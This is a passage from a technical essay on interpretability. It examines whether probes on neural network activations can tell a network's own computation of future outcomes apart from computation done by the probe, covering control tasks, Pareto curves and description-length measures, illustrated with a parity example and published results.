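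Pimentel and Cotterell trained linear and MLP probes on 50 dataset sizes, from a single example to a whole corpus, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. With very few examples, adding activations from BERT and two related models made predictions of dependency labels worse, because the probes overfitted. For parts of speech, probes given a random list of numbers for each word slowly approached the performance of probes given fastText's lists as the data increased. Both kinds of list identify the word, so they have the same mutual information with its part of speech, but probes can learn to use fastText's lists from fewer examples.

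On the eight junctions, a typical probe would probably need many more examples on network A than on network B. But the number needed depends on what the agent believes at the start. An agent that already knew that the final heading was the parity of some of the switches, but not which ones, would have 256 possibilities. Each informative example would halve them, so about ten random examples would usually be enough to identify the right switches. Bayesian mutual information therefore replaces an arbitrary limit on the probe's form with an equally debatable choice of prior.

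### Does a waterfall play chess?

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem before anyone probed a neural network. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes it as the waterfall argument. The laws of physics carry each initial state of a waterfall to a different final state. We can number some of the initial states, choose any rule that rearranges those numbers, and label each final state with the number that the rule assigns to its initial state. Under these labels the waterfall carries out the rule, which could represent a chess-playing program. John Searle and others used arguments of this kind to claim that what a computation means depends on an outside observer.

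Aaronson replies by asking how anyone would use the waterfall to choose a chess move. They would need a translator to turn a chess position into an initial state of the water, and the final state into a good move. The translator would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem itself. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't consult it and needs about the same time and memory.

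Complexity theorists faced the same difficulty in defining the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. They count a problem in P as hardest if a restricted program, usually one with very little memory, could solve every other problem in P when given access to that problem's solutions. If they allowed any polynomial-time program, every problem in P would qualify, because the program could ignore the solutions and do the work itself. Aaronson concludes from this that calling a waterfall equivalent to a chess program means something only if the translation is possible in a model of computation too weak to solve either problem.

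Treating the activations as the waterfall and the probe as the translator suggests a test for probing, which is whether access to the activations reduces the computation needed to get the answer. Network A's activations don't reduce it, because they are the switches, so any probe that works on them would work equally well on the input. A probe needs only 2 parameters on network B and 9 on network C, compared with 81 for the MLP probe described earlier. The test therefore counts the computation C has done, which linear usable information failed to do.

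Applying it to real networks is harder. The researcher needs to know the least computation required to predict the future without the activations, and a badly trained comparison probe would exaggerate how much computation the activations save. The result also depends on how the input is written down. Aaronson notes that factoring whole numbers would be trivial if they were always given as products of primes. Othello-GPT receives a list of moves, and later moves are easier to predict from a board than from such a list. Its activations would therefore reduce the computation needed for prediction even if the network only tracked the current position. Comparing prediction from the activations with prediction from the board would remove that particular saving.

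### Which predictors should count?

All these replies make the difference between readout and computation depend on a limit that the researcher chooses. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) makes a similar point about comparing networks, that two representations may differ for a restricted family of predictors but be equivalent for a more expressive one. Networks A and B, for example, differ by one bit for linear probes and not at all for MLPs with eight hidden units. Once the family of predictors V is fixed, the usable information is as objective as any other statistic. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, and deliberately do not say which family is correct.

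Aaronson's condition excludes any probe family that can already predict the future from the board, which narrows the choice but doesn't leave only one. Neither linear probes nor MLPs with two hidden units can compute the parity from the switches, so both are allowed, yet their results for network C differ by a full bit.

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, use the data to choose the type of probe. They score each pairing of a representation and a type of probe by its Bayesian evidence, which is the probability that the pairing gives to the observed labels, averaged over the probe's possible weights. The score is low if the probe is too simple to fit the labels, or so flexible that it spreads its probability over too many other labellings. Across 28 tasks, linear probes were enough for random representations, while a nonlinear probe sometimes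 scored higher for BERT's. This is a sensible way to find a good predictor, but that predictor may compute the answer itself. Given enough examples from network A, the evidence would be higher for an MLP that calculates the parity than for a linear probe that cannot.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) give a more principled answer in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. They propose that a probe should have the same form as the part of the network that reads the activations, so that it measures how much information that part could extract. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of language models that take audio, similarly uses linear probes because the models' last step, which turns activations into token scores, is linear.

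*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* tested probes with the same structure as BERT's attention heads. When applied to BERT, the probes extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about the grammatical structure of English sentences. They extracted far less from an untrained network. But BERT's own attention heads did not produce anything closely resembling grammatical trees. Such a probe gives only an upper limit on what a component actually extracts.

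The principle is awkward for lookahead because the family of predictors that best matches the network may not distinguish a stored answer from one the next layer would still have to compute. Each transformer layer contains an MLP, often with thousands of hidden units. If network A passed its eight switches to such an MLP, a probe of the same form could compute their parity and would gain 1 bit, just as it would on network B.

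## Does it help to allow only simple probes?

A common precaution is to use a probe much less powerful than the network. If no probe of a certain kind can predict the future move from the input, but one can predict it from the activations, the network must have done some of the computation needed to predict the move. Linear probes on network B meet both conditions.

This argument is sound, but its first premise concerns the task as well as the probe. A probe with very few weights may be too weak for one task and strong enough for another.

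### Ways to weaken a probe

The most common restriction is to allow only linear probes, which cannot even compare two switches. Linear probes can still be large, though. One that chooses among 45 parts of speech from 1,024 activations has about 46,000 weights. Limiting the probe's rank makes it compress the activations into a few weighted sums, perhaps ten, and score every answer from those sums. This leaves much less room to store separate facts about thousands of words.

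The equivalent for an MLP probe is a limit on the number of hidden units, which restricts how many intermediate values it can compute. Two hidden units are enough to finish network C's calculation but not to do all of network A's.

Researchers can also restrict the probe's input. In a board game, they might give it the activations for only a single square or a small patch, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. The probe then can't compute a route from walls and boxes elsewhere on the board unless the network has already moved that information into those activations. Hewitt and Liang give a similar reason for the usual practice in language research of probing the activations for one word or a pair of words.

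Other restrictions apply to training. A probe trained on few examples may learn a general rule but not a long table of arbitrary answers. Weight decay penalises large weights. Dropout sets randomly chosen inputs and hidden values to zero at each training step, which discourages the probe from relying on any one of them. Early stopping ends training after a fixed number of steps. These measures make complicated functions harder to learn but don't necessarily rule them out, so they support the argument for simple probes less strongly than a strict limit on the probe's form does.

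### Control tasks

To test whether such restrictions work, Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks, which a probe can learn only by memorising. One of them used the random part-of-speech tags described earlier. In the real task, the probe labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task used random tags from the same 45, and common tags came up more often in both tasks. A word like "run" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but its control label is always the same. The language model can't have learned these labels, because they are random.

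The second real task was to find each word's grammatical parent, the word it depends on. The answer is a position in the sentence, so the researchers randomly assigned each word one of three rules: always choose itself, the first word, or the last word.

*Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, using 39,832 training sentences. They compared MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units against a linear probe for predicting parts of speech and a bilinear probe for predicting parents. For each probe, they chose restrictions that raised selectivity without lowering accuracy much. The table gives accuracies in percent, and small mismatches in the subtraction are due to rounding.

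| Task and probe | Real / control accuracy, unrestricted | Selectivity | Real / control accuracy, restricted | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 / 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.0 / 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Parts of speech, MLP with 1 hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 | 4.5 | 97.2 / 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Parts of speech, MLP with 2 hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 | 4.2 | 97.2 / 81.7 | 15.4 |
| Parents, bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 | 6.6 | 91.0 / 83.1 | 7.9 |
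| Parents, MLP with 1 hidden layer | 92.3 / 93.0 | −0.7 | 90.5 / 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Parents, MLP with 2 hidden layers | 93.9 / 92.0 | 1.9 | 92.8 / 89.8 | 3.0 |

For parts of speech, the MLPs were only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but far better at memorising, so their small advantage may reflect their own power rather than anything about ELMo. For parents, the MLPs' advantage was larger, and the MLP with two hidden layers kept some of it when restricted. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe misses some information about sentence structure.

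Drastically shrinking the probe was the most effective restriction for parts of speech. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the one-layer MLP's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also helped with parts of speech, but it greatly reduced accuracy in predicting parents. Weight decay worked at the right strength. Dropout was the most popular restriction at the time, but at a rate of 0.4 it slightly lowered the selectivity of both part-of-speech MLPs, although it raised the bilinear probe's from 6.6 to 16.7. Early stopping made little difference for parts of speech but helped the MLPs that predicted parents.

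The probes also made different mistakes. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular label. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined two separate signals, one for plurals and one for names. If so, the MLP computed this distinction itself instead of reading one that ELMo had already computed.

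Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. A linear probe labelled parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

### How selectivity relates to information gain

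Selectivity has a close relative in information gain, the measure that Pimentel and colleagues proposed. A control task keeps the activations and randomises the labels, while information gain keeps the labels and removes information from the activations. Zhu and Rudzicz compared the two by measuring both in terms of loss instead of accuracy. If C is the control label, T the real one and R the activations, selectivity becomes

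H_q(C|R) − H_q(T|R) = I(T;R) + KL_C − KL_T + constant

Here KL_C and KL_T measure how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones on the control task and the real task, respectively. The error in the usual estimate of information gain is also a difference between two KL divergences. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the two criteria are equivalent if the randomisation is perfect.

Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations, but Hewitt and Liang's labels aren't, because activations that identify a word also determine its label. For a fixed set of activations, this dependence changes only the constant, so the equation still applies when comparing probes.

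The experimental support is weaker. Zhu and Rudzicz trained part-of-speech probes with more than 10,000 settings on multilingual BERT and ranked them by each criterion. The rank correlations between the criteria were only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The paper nevertheless reports that the criteria "highly agree", and defends this by noting that two rankings by the same criterion, one using accuracy and the other using loss, had correlations just as low, between 0.06 and 0.18.

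The equation also shows why selectivity is of limited use for detecting lookahead. Networks A, B and C have the same mutual information with the final heading, so their selectivities can differ only through the two KL divergences, which measure how well the probe learned each task.

### Memorising and simulating are different abilities

A probe that memorises random labels poorly may still apply a rule well. For example, if the track had 20 junctions and network A copied all 20 switches into its activations, the probe described earlier for eight junctions would need 20 hidden units and 441 parameters. It would predict the final heading perfectly by computing the parity itself.

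The control task labels each of the 1,048,576 possible switch settings by a coin toss. If the probe stores each parameter as a 32-bit number, it has only 14,112 bits to store about a million coin tosses. By a counting argument, no choice of parameters gets more than 57% of these labels right, except with negligible probability. The probe's selectivity is therefore at least 43 points out of a possible 50, even though the network did none of the computation. The rule is short enough to fit into a small probe, but the random labels follow no rule that would shorten them.

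*Refit the Probe* (2026) used control labels on rule-based tasks, including parity. The control probes for parity scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. This gap rules out memorisation, but an MLP probe that calculated the parity itself would have produced the same gap.

Control tasks add even less when every test case is new, because memorised answers are then useless. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) probed language models for the number of times a given letter occurs in a word. No word appeared in both the training and test data, so they saw no need for control tasks. This split does stop memorisation from helping, but the probe might still do the counting itself. If the activations separately encoded whether each position in the word held a "p", a linear probe could add up those values to get the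 count.

Positions in the middle of a chess game seldom recur, so if a control task gave each position a random label, the control probe would usually score at chance. Selectivity would then equal ordinary accuracy minus a constant. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found a similar effect in language. When the test data contained only word sequences absent from training, the control probes did worse than guessing the average, so selectivity was higher than the real score. On many of the paper's tasks, selectivity rose and fell during training almost exactly as the real score did.

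### A linear probe can look ahead by itself

Linear probes are among the most selective, but they can compute some futures easily. Imagine a puck sliding without friction, and a network whose activations include its position x and its velocity v. After k steps the puck will be at

x + kv

The puck's position k steps ahead is a weighted sum of two activations, with weights 1 and k. A linear probe can therefore predict where the puck will be in one step or a thousand with the same number of weights, even if the network represents only the present.

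If the input includes x and v as numbers, a linear probe on the input will do as well as one on the network, which reveals the problem. If the input is a video, a linear probe on the pixels may fail. In that case the network has done something useful, but it may only have computed the puck's current position and velocity.

The same thing can happen when the motion follows a nonlinear rule. Suppose that x halves at each step while y grows by x². After two steps, y has become y + x² + (x/2)², which is y + 1.25x². This is a weighted sum of y and x², though not of x and y. A linear probe can therefore predict the future value of y if the activations hold x² as well as y, even though both describe only the present.

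Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, present a general theorem of this kind, based on a mathematical tool called the Koopman operator. Under certain assumptions, and given enough data, weighted sums of enough functions of the present state can predict a future state to any desired accuracy. They offer the theorem as a reason to expect that probes on a robot's activations will succeed. That success should be interpreted with caution, because none of those functions has to involve lookahead.

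Even an untrained network can compute many different functions of this kind. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden coordinates through a fixed random transformation and then an untrained ReLU network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly. The effect was weaker in DINOv3, a real vision network. Linear probes explained 88% of the variation in the positions of objects in drawn scenes when the network was trained and 33% when it was not. Tuning the probe raised the untrained figure to 66%, so training still mattered but did not account for the whole score.

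A linear probe may also find an intermediate result that the network doesn't use in the expected way. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to write a number N in base B and give the digit in position D. The standard formula first computes the quotient N/B^D. A linear probe explained 96% of the variation in this quotient from the activations at the token for D, but much of the quotient was already linearly readable before training. They then replaced the information flowing from this token to the output with information from another example. The answer changed when the examples differed in D but never when they differed only in N or B, so this route carried the digit position and not the quotient.

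### A linear probe can miss the network's work

Network C shows the opposite failure. It has reduced the eight switches to the half-parities p and q, but a researcher who used only linear probes, fitted by logistic regression, would see no difference between C and A. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar case in grammar research, where a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

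A slightly stronger probe would fix the problem for C. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes that a family of nonlinear probes should stay the same when the activations are shifted or put through a linear change of coordinates. Quadratic probes, which can also use products of two activations, meet this condition. On C the final heading is p + q − 2pq, so a quadratic probe can gain the full bit. On A it gains nothing, because the parity of eight fair switches is uncorrelated with any product of fewer than eight of them. But any limit on the probe also makes it miss some partly finished calculations. A quadratic probe gains nothing from a network that has stored the parity of each pair of switches, because combining those four parities takes a product of four.

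Early work on Othello-GPT shows how this can mislead researchers. *Emergent World Representations* used probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. The ranges below cover the network's eight layers.

| Probe | Errors on the trained network | Errors on an untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4–23.1% | 26.7–28.9% |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 1.7–11.3% | 25.4–26.4% |

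The linear probes did only a little better on the trained network than on the untrained one, which suggested that the trained network had no simple encoding of the board. At the seventh layer, replacing a linear probe with an MLP reduced the error rate from 22.2% to 1.7% on the trained network, but only from 28.7% to 26.2% on the untrained one. The MLP's extra power helped mainly when the network had learned something the probe could use. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

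In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used probes that reached 99.6% accuracy to find the linear "mine" and "yours" code mentioned earlier.

So the first linear probes failed because of the labels. Nanda and colleagues give a similar example from physics. If a network that calculates gravity has an activation equal to the square of the distance between two objects, a linear probe can read the squared distance exactly but not the distance. Whether the network's representation counts as linear depends on which quantity the researcher probes for.

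### When MLP probes do no better

If an MLP probe doesn't outperform a linear one, its extra power has not raised the score. Molinari and colleagues reported such a result for OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm using a camera image and a written instruction. Their probes predicted how the model's embedding, its initial encoding of the scene, would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 time steps. The linear probe scored higher in 42 of 48 comparisons, and the MLP in the other six. The difference was significant at the 95% confidence level in 13 comparisons, and the linear probe scored higher in all of them.

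The comparison makes it unlikely that these scores depended on nonlinear calculation by the probe, but the activations may still contain further information in nonlinear form. The MLPs' hidden layers were twice as wide as their inputs, enough to pass every activation through unchanged, since u = max(0, u) − max(0, −u). Each MLP could have matched the linear probe exactly, so it must have scored lower because of its training. With 4,096 activations as input, the first layer alone has about 33.5 million weights, while the dataset had fewer than 67,000 time steps from 400 episodes. The researchers acknowledge that so little data may have put the MLPs at a disadvantage.

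The success of the linear probes also doesn't show that OpenVLA predicts the consequences of its actions. The probes predicted changes in the scene better from the model's activations than from embeddings of the current image. But the model has to compute the arm's next movement to output it, and a linear probe could extrapolate from that movement much as it would from the puck's velocity. In the longest tasks, the best probe explained 9% of the variation one step ahead and 52% thirty steps ahead. The researchers attribute the increase to noise, which dominates over short intervals. Extrapolation from a steady movement could produce the same pattern, because the distance travelled grows with every step while the noise in a single image does not.

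## What is gained by weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity?

Any fixed limit on a probe's complexity makes it miss some calculations the network has partly finished. Researchers can avoid choosing a limit by training probes of many sizes and reporting how accuracy rises with complexity.

### Pareto probing

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) argues that accuracy and simplicity each give absurd results when used alone. Preferring the most accurate probe leads back to mutual information and its problems. A very simple probe can use little beyond a word's identity, so preferring the simplest probes favours a one-hot code, which identifies each word and carries no other information.

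"Pareto Probing" calls a probe Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Plotting the optimal probes with complexity on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis gives a curve called the Pareto frontier. The *Pareto hypervolume* is the area under this curve, and a representation scores well if simple probes are already accurate on it. The area is finite only if the researcher sets a maximum complexity. The paper recommends publishing the curve alongside the area.

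For linear probes, the researchers measured complexity by the rank of the weight table W or by its nuclear norm. The norm is the sum of W's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how strongly W stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. To produce probes with different norms, they trained each one to minimise

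loss + λ(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

and varied λ.

"Pareto Probing" measures an MLP probe's complexity by its capacity to memorise. It shuffles the labels in the training data, trains the probe on them, and records the probe's accuracy on those same examples. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks give a word the same random label every time it appears, but here the label can differ between occurrences, so the probe has to memorise each occurrence.

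For each combination of task, language and representation, the researchers trained 100 linear probes and 50 MLPs with up to five hidden layers. When they measured complexity by the nuclear norm, fastText or the one-hot code gave higher accuracy than BERT at every level of complexity for labelling parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. The one-hot code may have had an unfair advantage, because training adjusted the numbers representing each word along with the probe, while the norm included only the probe's weights.

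Pimentel and colleagues blamed the task, part-of-speech tagging, because looking up each word's most common label in the training data gave the right answer for 86% of English words, which left little for context to add. They therefore tried dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find every word's grammatical parent and so recover the structure of the whole sentence. The table gives hypervolumes with memorisation as the measure of complexity.

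| Language | Parts of speech, BERT / fastText | Parsing, BERT / fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.35 |
| English | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.40 |
| Finnish | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.38 |
| Marathi | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.25 / 0.27 |
| Turkish | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.39 / 0.35 |

BERT's lead is much clearer in parsing, except in Marathi, where fastText stayed slightly ahead. Pimentel and Cotterell dispute the conclusion that probing needs harder tasks. They argue that even parts of speech are hard to predict from few examples, so varying the amount of training data would also reveal the differences. Either way, an easy target produces a flat curve. If a lookup table can guess most of a chess network's future moves, for instance because recaptures are usually forced, the curve will be nearly flat whether or not the network looks ahead.

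### Curves for the eight junctions

The frontier can be computed exactly for the eight-junction example. Each probe applies a logistic function to a weighted sum of products of activations, and its complexity is the largest number of activations it may multiply together. Linear probes have complexity 1 and quadratic probes have complexity 2. The table shows the bits gained about the final heading, and the area under each curve as a fraction of the largest possible area. It includes a network that stored the parity of each pair of switches.

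| Network | Limit 1 | Limits 2–3 | Limits 4–7 | Limit 8 | Area up to limit 8 | Area up to limit 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: switches only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.93 |
| Four pair parities | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.97 |
| C: two half-parities | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.99 |
| B: switches and final parity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The full curve of probe accuracy against complexity separates all four networks, which no single limit on complexity does, and orders them by how much of the calculation they have done.

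The last column shows a weakness of the hypervolume. If the researcher allows very complex probes, most of the area comes from probes that can do the whole calculation themselves, so the four scores are almost equal. Their order also depends on the family of probes. If computing the parity of any set of activations counted as one unit of complexity, all four curves would be identical.

Network A's activations are the switches, so its curve is also the input's curve. The gap between this curve and another network's measures what that network added. Without the input's curve, a high score for B would not show whether B computed the final heading or copied it from a sign beside the track.

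On real networks, researchers can only estimate the frontier, which is the best accuracy possible at each level of complexity, because they can compare only the probes they trained. Large probes trained on little data may be much less accurate than the best probes of the same form.

### Description length

A different approach combines accuracy and complexity into one number. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have a network's activations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. If they share a probe that gives the true label probability p, that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a good probe compresses the labels. Bob does not start with Alice's trained probe, so the total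 must also include the bits needed to send it to him.

The *variational code* pays this cost directly. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a probability distribution α over the probe's weights. Training then produces a second distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that have to be exact and wide for the others. With hᵢ for the activations of example i and yᵢ for its label, the length is

L_var = KL(β‖α) − average over θ drawn from β of Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)

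The first term is the code length of the weights θ, and the second is the code length of the labels. A weight that can vary without harming the predictions adds little to the first term, because Alice does not need to specify it precisely.

The *online code* never sends the weights. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without compression. Both people then train the same probe on those labels, starting from the same random seed, and Alice uses it to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all n labels have arrived. If θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, and there are S blocks, the length is

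L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ (from i = 1 to S − 1) log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

A probe that learns from few examples starts compressing early, which shortens the total code length. This code measures the probe's complexity as the extra bits used while the probe is still learning.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The codes cover 950,028 training labels. One kbit is 1,000 bits.

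| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Variational code, real / control | Online code, real / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 kbits | 173 / 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 kbits | 96 / 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 kbits | 115 / 717 kbits |

On layer 2, the probe's accuracy was only 8 points higher on the real labels than on the random ones, but the random labels took about six times as many bits to encode. On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels, but their code was still much longer. The variational code also removes hidden units that the probe doesn't need. On layer 2, the inputs to the probe's last two stages were left with 75 and 41 units for the real labels, and 308 and 481 for the random labels.

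Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed reversed the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy but not by code length. The online and variational codes usually agreed. One exception was layer 2 on a task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. There, the online code was shorter for the trained ELMo than for an ELMo with random weights (55 against 65 kbits), but the variational code was slightly longer (56.8 against 54.3 kbits).

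*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still recommends description length for weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Unlike a Pareto curve, description length sets a fixed trade-off between the two, because a bit used to encode the probe counts the same as a bit used to encode the labels. Pimentel and colleagues object that this trade-off depends on the distribution over weights that the sender and receiver agree on, and a researcher can choose a distribution that favours some probes over others.

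### How the cost of the probe fades

If describing a probe takes M bits and encoding each label with its help takes ℓ bits, sending n labels takes M + nℓ bits, or M/n + ℓ per label. The probe's share shrinks as n grows. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the 81-parameter MLP that computes the final heading from network A takes 2,592 bits, while the linear probe on network B takes 64. Both predict almost perfectly, so ℓ is close to zero. With 10,000 labels, the length per label is 0.26 bits on A and 0.006 on B. With a million, it is 0.0026 and 0.00006, and both networks seem to hold the answer already. The totals still differ by 2,528 bits, so total lengths for the same number of labels are more informative than bits per label.

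Even the totals can mislead when the network's own forecast is imperfect. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, give an example using parity. One representation is a copy of the answer that is sometimes wrong, and the other is the raw bits. The noisy copy is better when there are few labels. With enough labels, the raw bits become better, because a learner can work out which bits matter and predict the answer perfectly.

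The same reversal could hide lookahead. Suppose a network forecasts the final heading but is wrong one time in ten, and keeps no record of the later switches. Each label then takes at least 0.47 bits to encode, however many labels there are. With a 64-bit linear probe, this network has a shorter code than network A up to about 5,400 labels, and a longer one after that. A researcher with 100,000 labels would conclude that the future was much easier to extract from network A, which had computed nothing about it.

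Whitney and colleagues found that the ranking of ELMo's layers also depends on the size of the dataset. With 461 labels, layer 0 had the shortest code for parts of speech, and with 474,838 labels layer 1 did. They propose choosing a tolerable loss, ε, in advance and counting only the loss above it:

surplus description length = Σ (from i = 1 to ∞) max(0, L(i) − ε)

Here L(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i examples. Once the probe reaches the tolerance ε, further data adds nothing to the surplus. With 461 labels, no layer's probe had reached the tolerance, so the method gave only lower bounds. Reporting these is more honest than ranking the layers. Pimentel and Cotterell point out that the surplus over the lowest possible loss can grow without limit, because more data keeps refining the probe's weights. Setting ε above that lowest loss avoids the problem, but the researcher then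 has to decide how accurate the probe's forecast must be.

### Probing for whole responses

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, varied the size of their probes in a study of future text. They asked whether a language model's activations at the end of a prompt predict properties of the response it is about to write. There were six targets:

- the length of the response in tokens
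- the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem
- which animal appears in a story
- which option the model picks after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard multiple-choice question is correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement matches the truth

The researchers tested four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, including versions of Llama and Mistral, along with their base models. Each probe was an MLP with one hidden layer. The researchers ran a grid search over eleven widths, from 1 to 1,024 hidden units, at every layer, and reported the best combination. The predicted lengths and step counts correlated with the real ones, strongly for the chat models, and the probes predicted the other four targets well above chance. Probes trained on one dataset still worked on another, though less accurately, for example when they were moved between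 two collections of maths problems.

Probe accuracy stopped rising at or below 128 hidden units on every task. It levelled off at about 8 units for correctness and factual consistency, 16 for length and number of steps, and 32 for the animal and the chosen option. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the plans are salient in the activations. But a limit of 8 hidden units is less restrictive than it sounds, because a probe that size has about 33,000 weights when it reads 4,096 activations, as in Llama-2-7B.

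The conclusion that the models plan rests partly on a definition. The paper counts any non-trivial prediction by a probe as "response planning", which treats a predictable future as proof that the model computed it. The researchers compared their probes with random guessing and, for length, with the model's own estimate, which was much worse. Neither comparison used the text of the prompt.

A probe may be able to predict a great deal about a response from the prompt alone. A question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem calls for a longer answer than a request for a date, and an obscure medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer than an easy one. *ELIS* (2025), a system for scheduling requests to language models, predicts response lengths with a separate text encoder that reads the prompt but has no access to the language model's activations, so it cannot be reading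 a plan from them. The model's poor estimates of its own response lengths don't show that the probe found a hidden plan, because the probe learned from many examples of prompts and the lengths that followed, while the model was given only an instruction or a few examples.

The data also included positions partway through a response, a few tokens before the model named the animal or the option. In one of the paper's examples, the model explains that someone who wants company would go to a populated area and then picks "populated areas", so the answer is almost written out in the text just before the choice.

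Accuracy that levels off at a small probe width shows that the target is an easy function of the activations, but not whether the model or the prompt made it easy. To find out, a researcher could train probes of the same eleven widths on a representation of the prompt, such as word counts or the output of a separate text encoder. If their accuracy rose as early and as high, the activations would have added nothing. Lower accuracy would be some evidence of computation by the model, although the encoder might represent the prompt less well.

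*Why2Speak* (2026) compared probes on a model's activations with a classifier that used weighted word counts from the prompt, with both predicting whether the model would decide to intervene. The probes did only modestly better before the model had written any reasoning, but their lead was much larger afterward. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a classifier trained on the prompt's text and a constant guess of the most common answer.

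Dong and colleagues offer further evidence of planning. Within each family of models, probes did better on larger models, and prediction often improved over several layers. Both findings suggest that the model's processing makes the targets easier to predict. But larger models and later layers may also represent the prompt's topic and difficulty more clearly, which would help a probe even if the model had not planned any of its response. The paper does not establish whether the information the probes used influences what the model writes.

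### Parameters and serial steps

Every measure of complexity so far depends on the number or size of the probe's weights, or on what it can memorise. Simulating the future can require very few weights if the probe uses them repeatedly. On network A, a recurrent probe could read the switches one at a time and keep a running value r, which starts at 0. After each switch s it would replace r with

max(0, r − s) + max(0, s − r)

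The update leaves r unchanged if s is 0 and flips it if s is 1, so after eight steps r is the final parity. The update has 9 parameters, and turning r into a probability takes 2 more. The total would still be 11 for any number of junctions, provided the activations store every switch in the same format. A shared format is plausible in networks that process each token or each square of a board with the same weights.

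| Network and probe | Parameters | Nonlinear steps in sequence | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, MLP | 81 | 1 | 72 |
| A, recurrent | 11 | 8 | 49 |
| C, MLP | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| C, recurrent | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| B, linear | 2 | 0 | 1 |

By parameter count, the recurrent probes on A and C are equally simple, although one does the whole calculation and the other only finishes it. Description length has the same problem. At 32 bits per parameter, the recurrent probe on A takes 352 bits and the MLP on C takes 288. Measures based on memorisation do even worse. The recurrent probe could get no more than about 52% of the random labels right on the 20-junction control task, so these measures would rank it among the simplest possible probes.

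Counting only the steps would be just as misleading, because the MLPs on A and C both take one step. Counting both parameters and steps distinguishes the networks, because any probe in the table that works on A needs either many more parameters or many more steps than the MLP on C. Counting multiplications also distinguishes them, but it is a poor measure for real networks, where even a linear probe may multiply tens of thousands of activations by weights.

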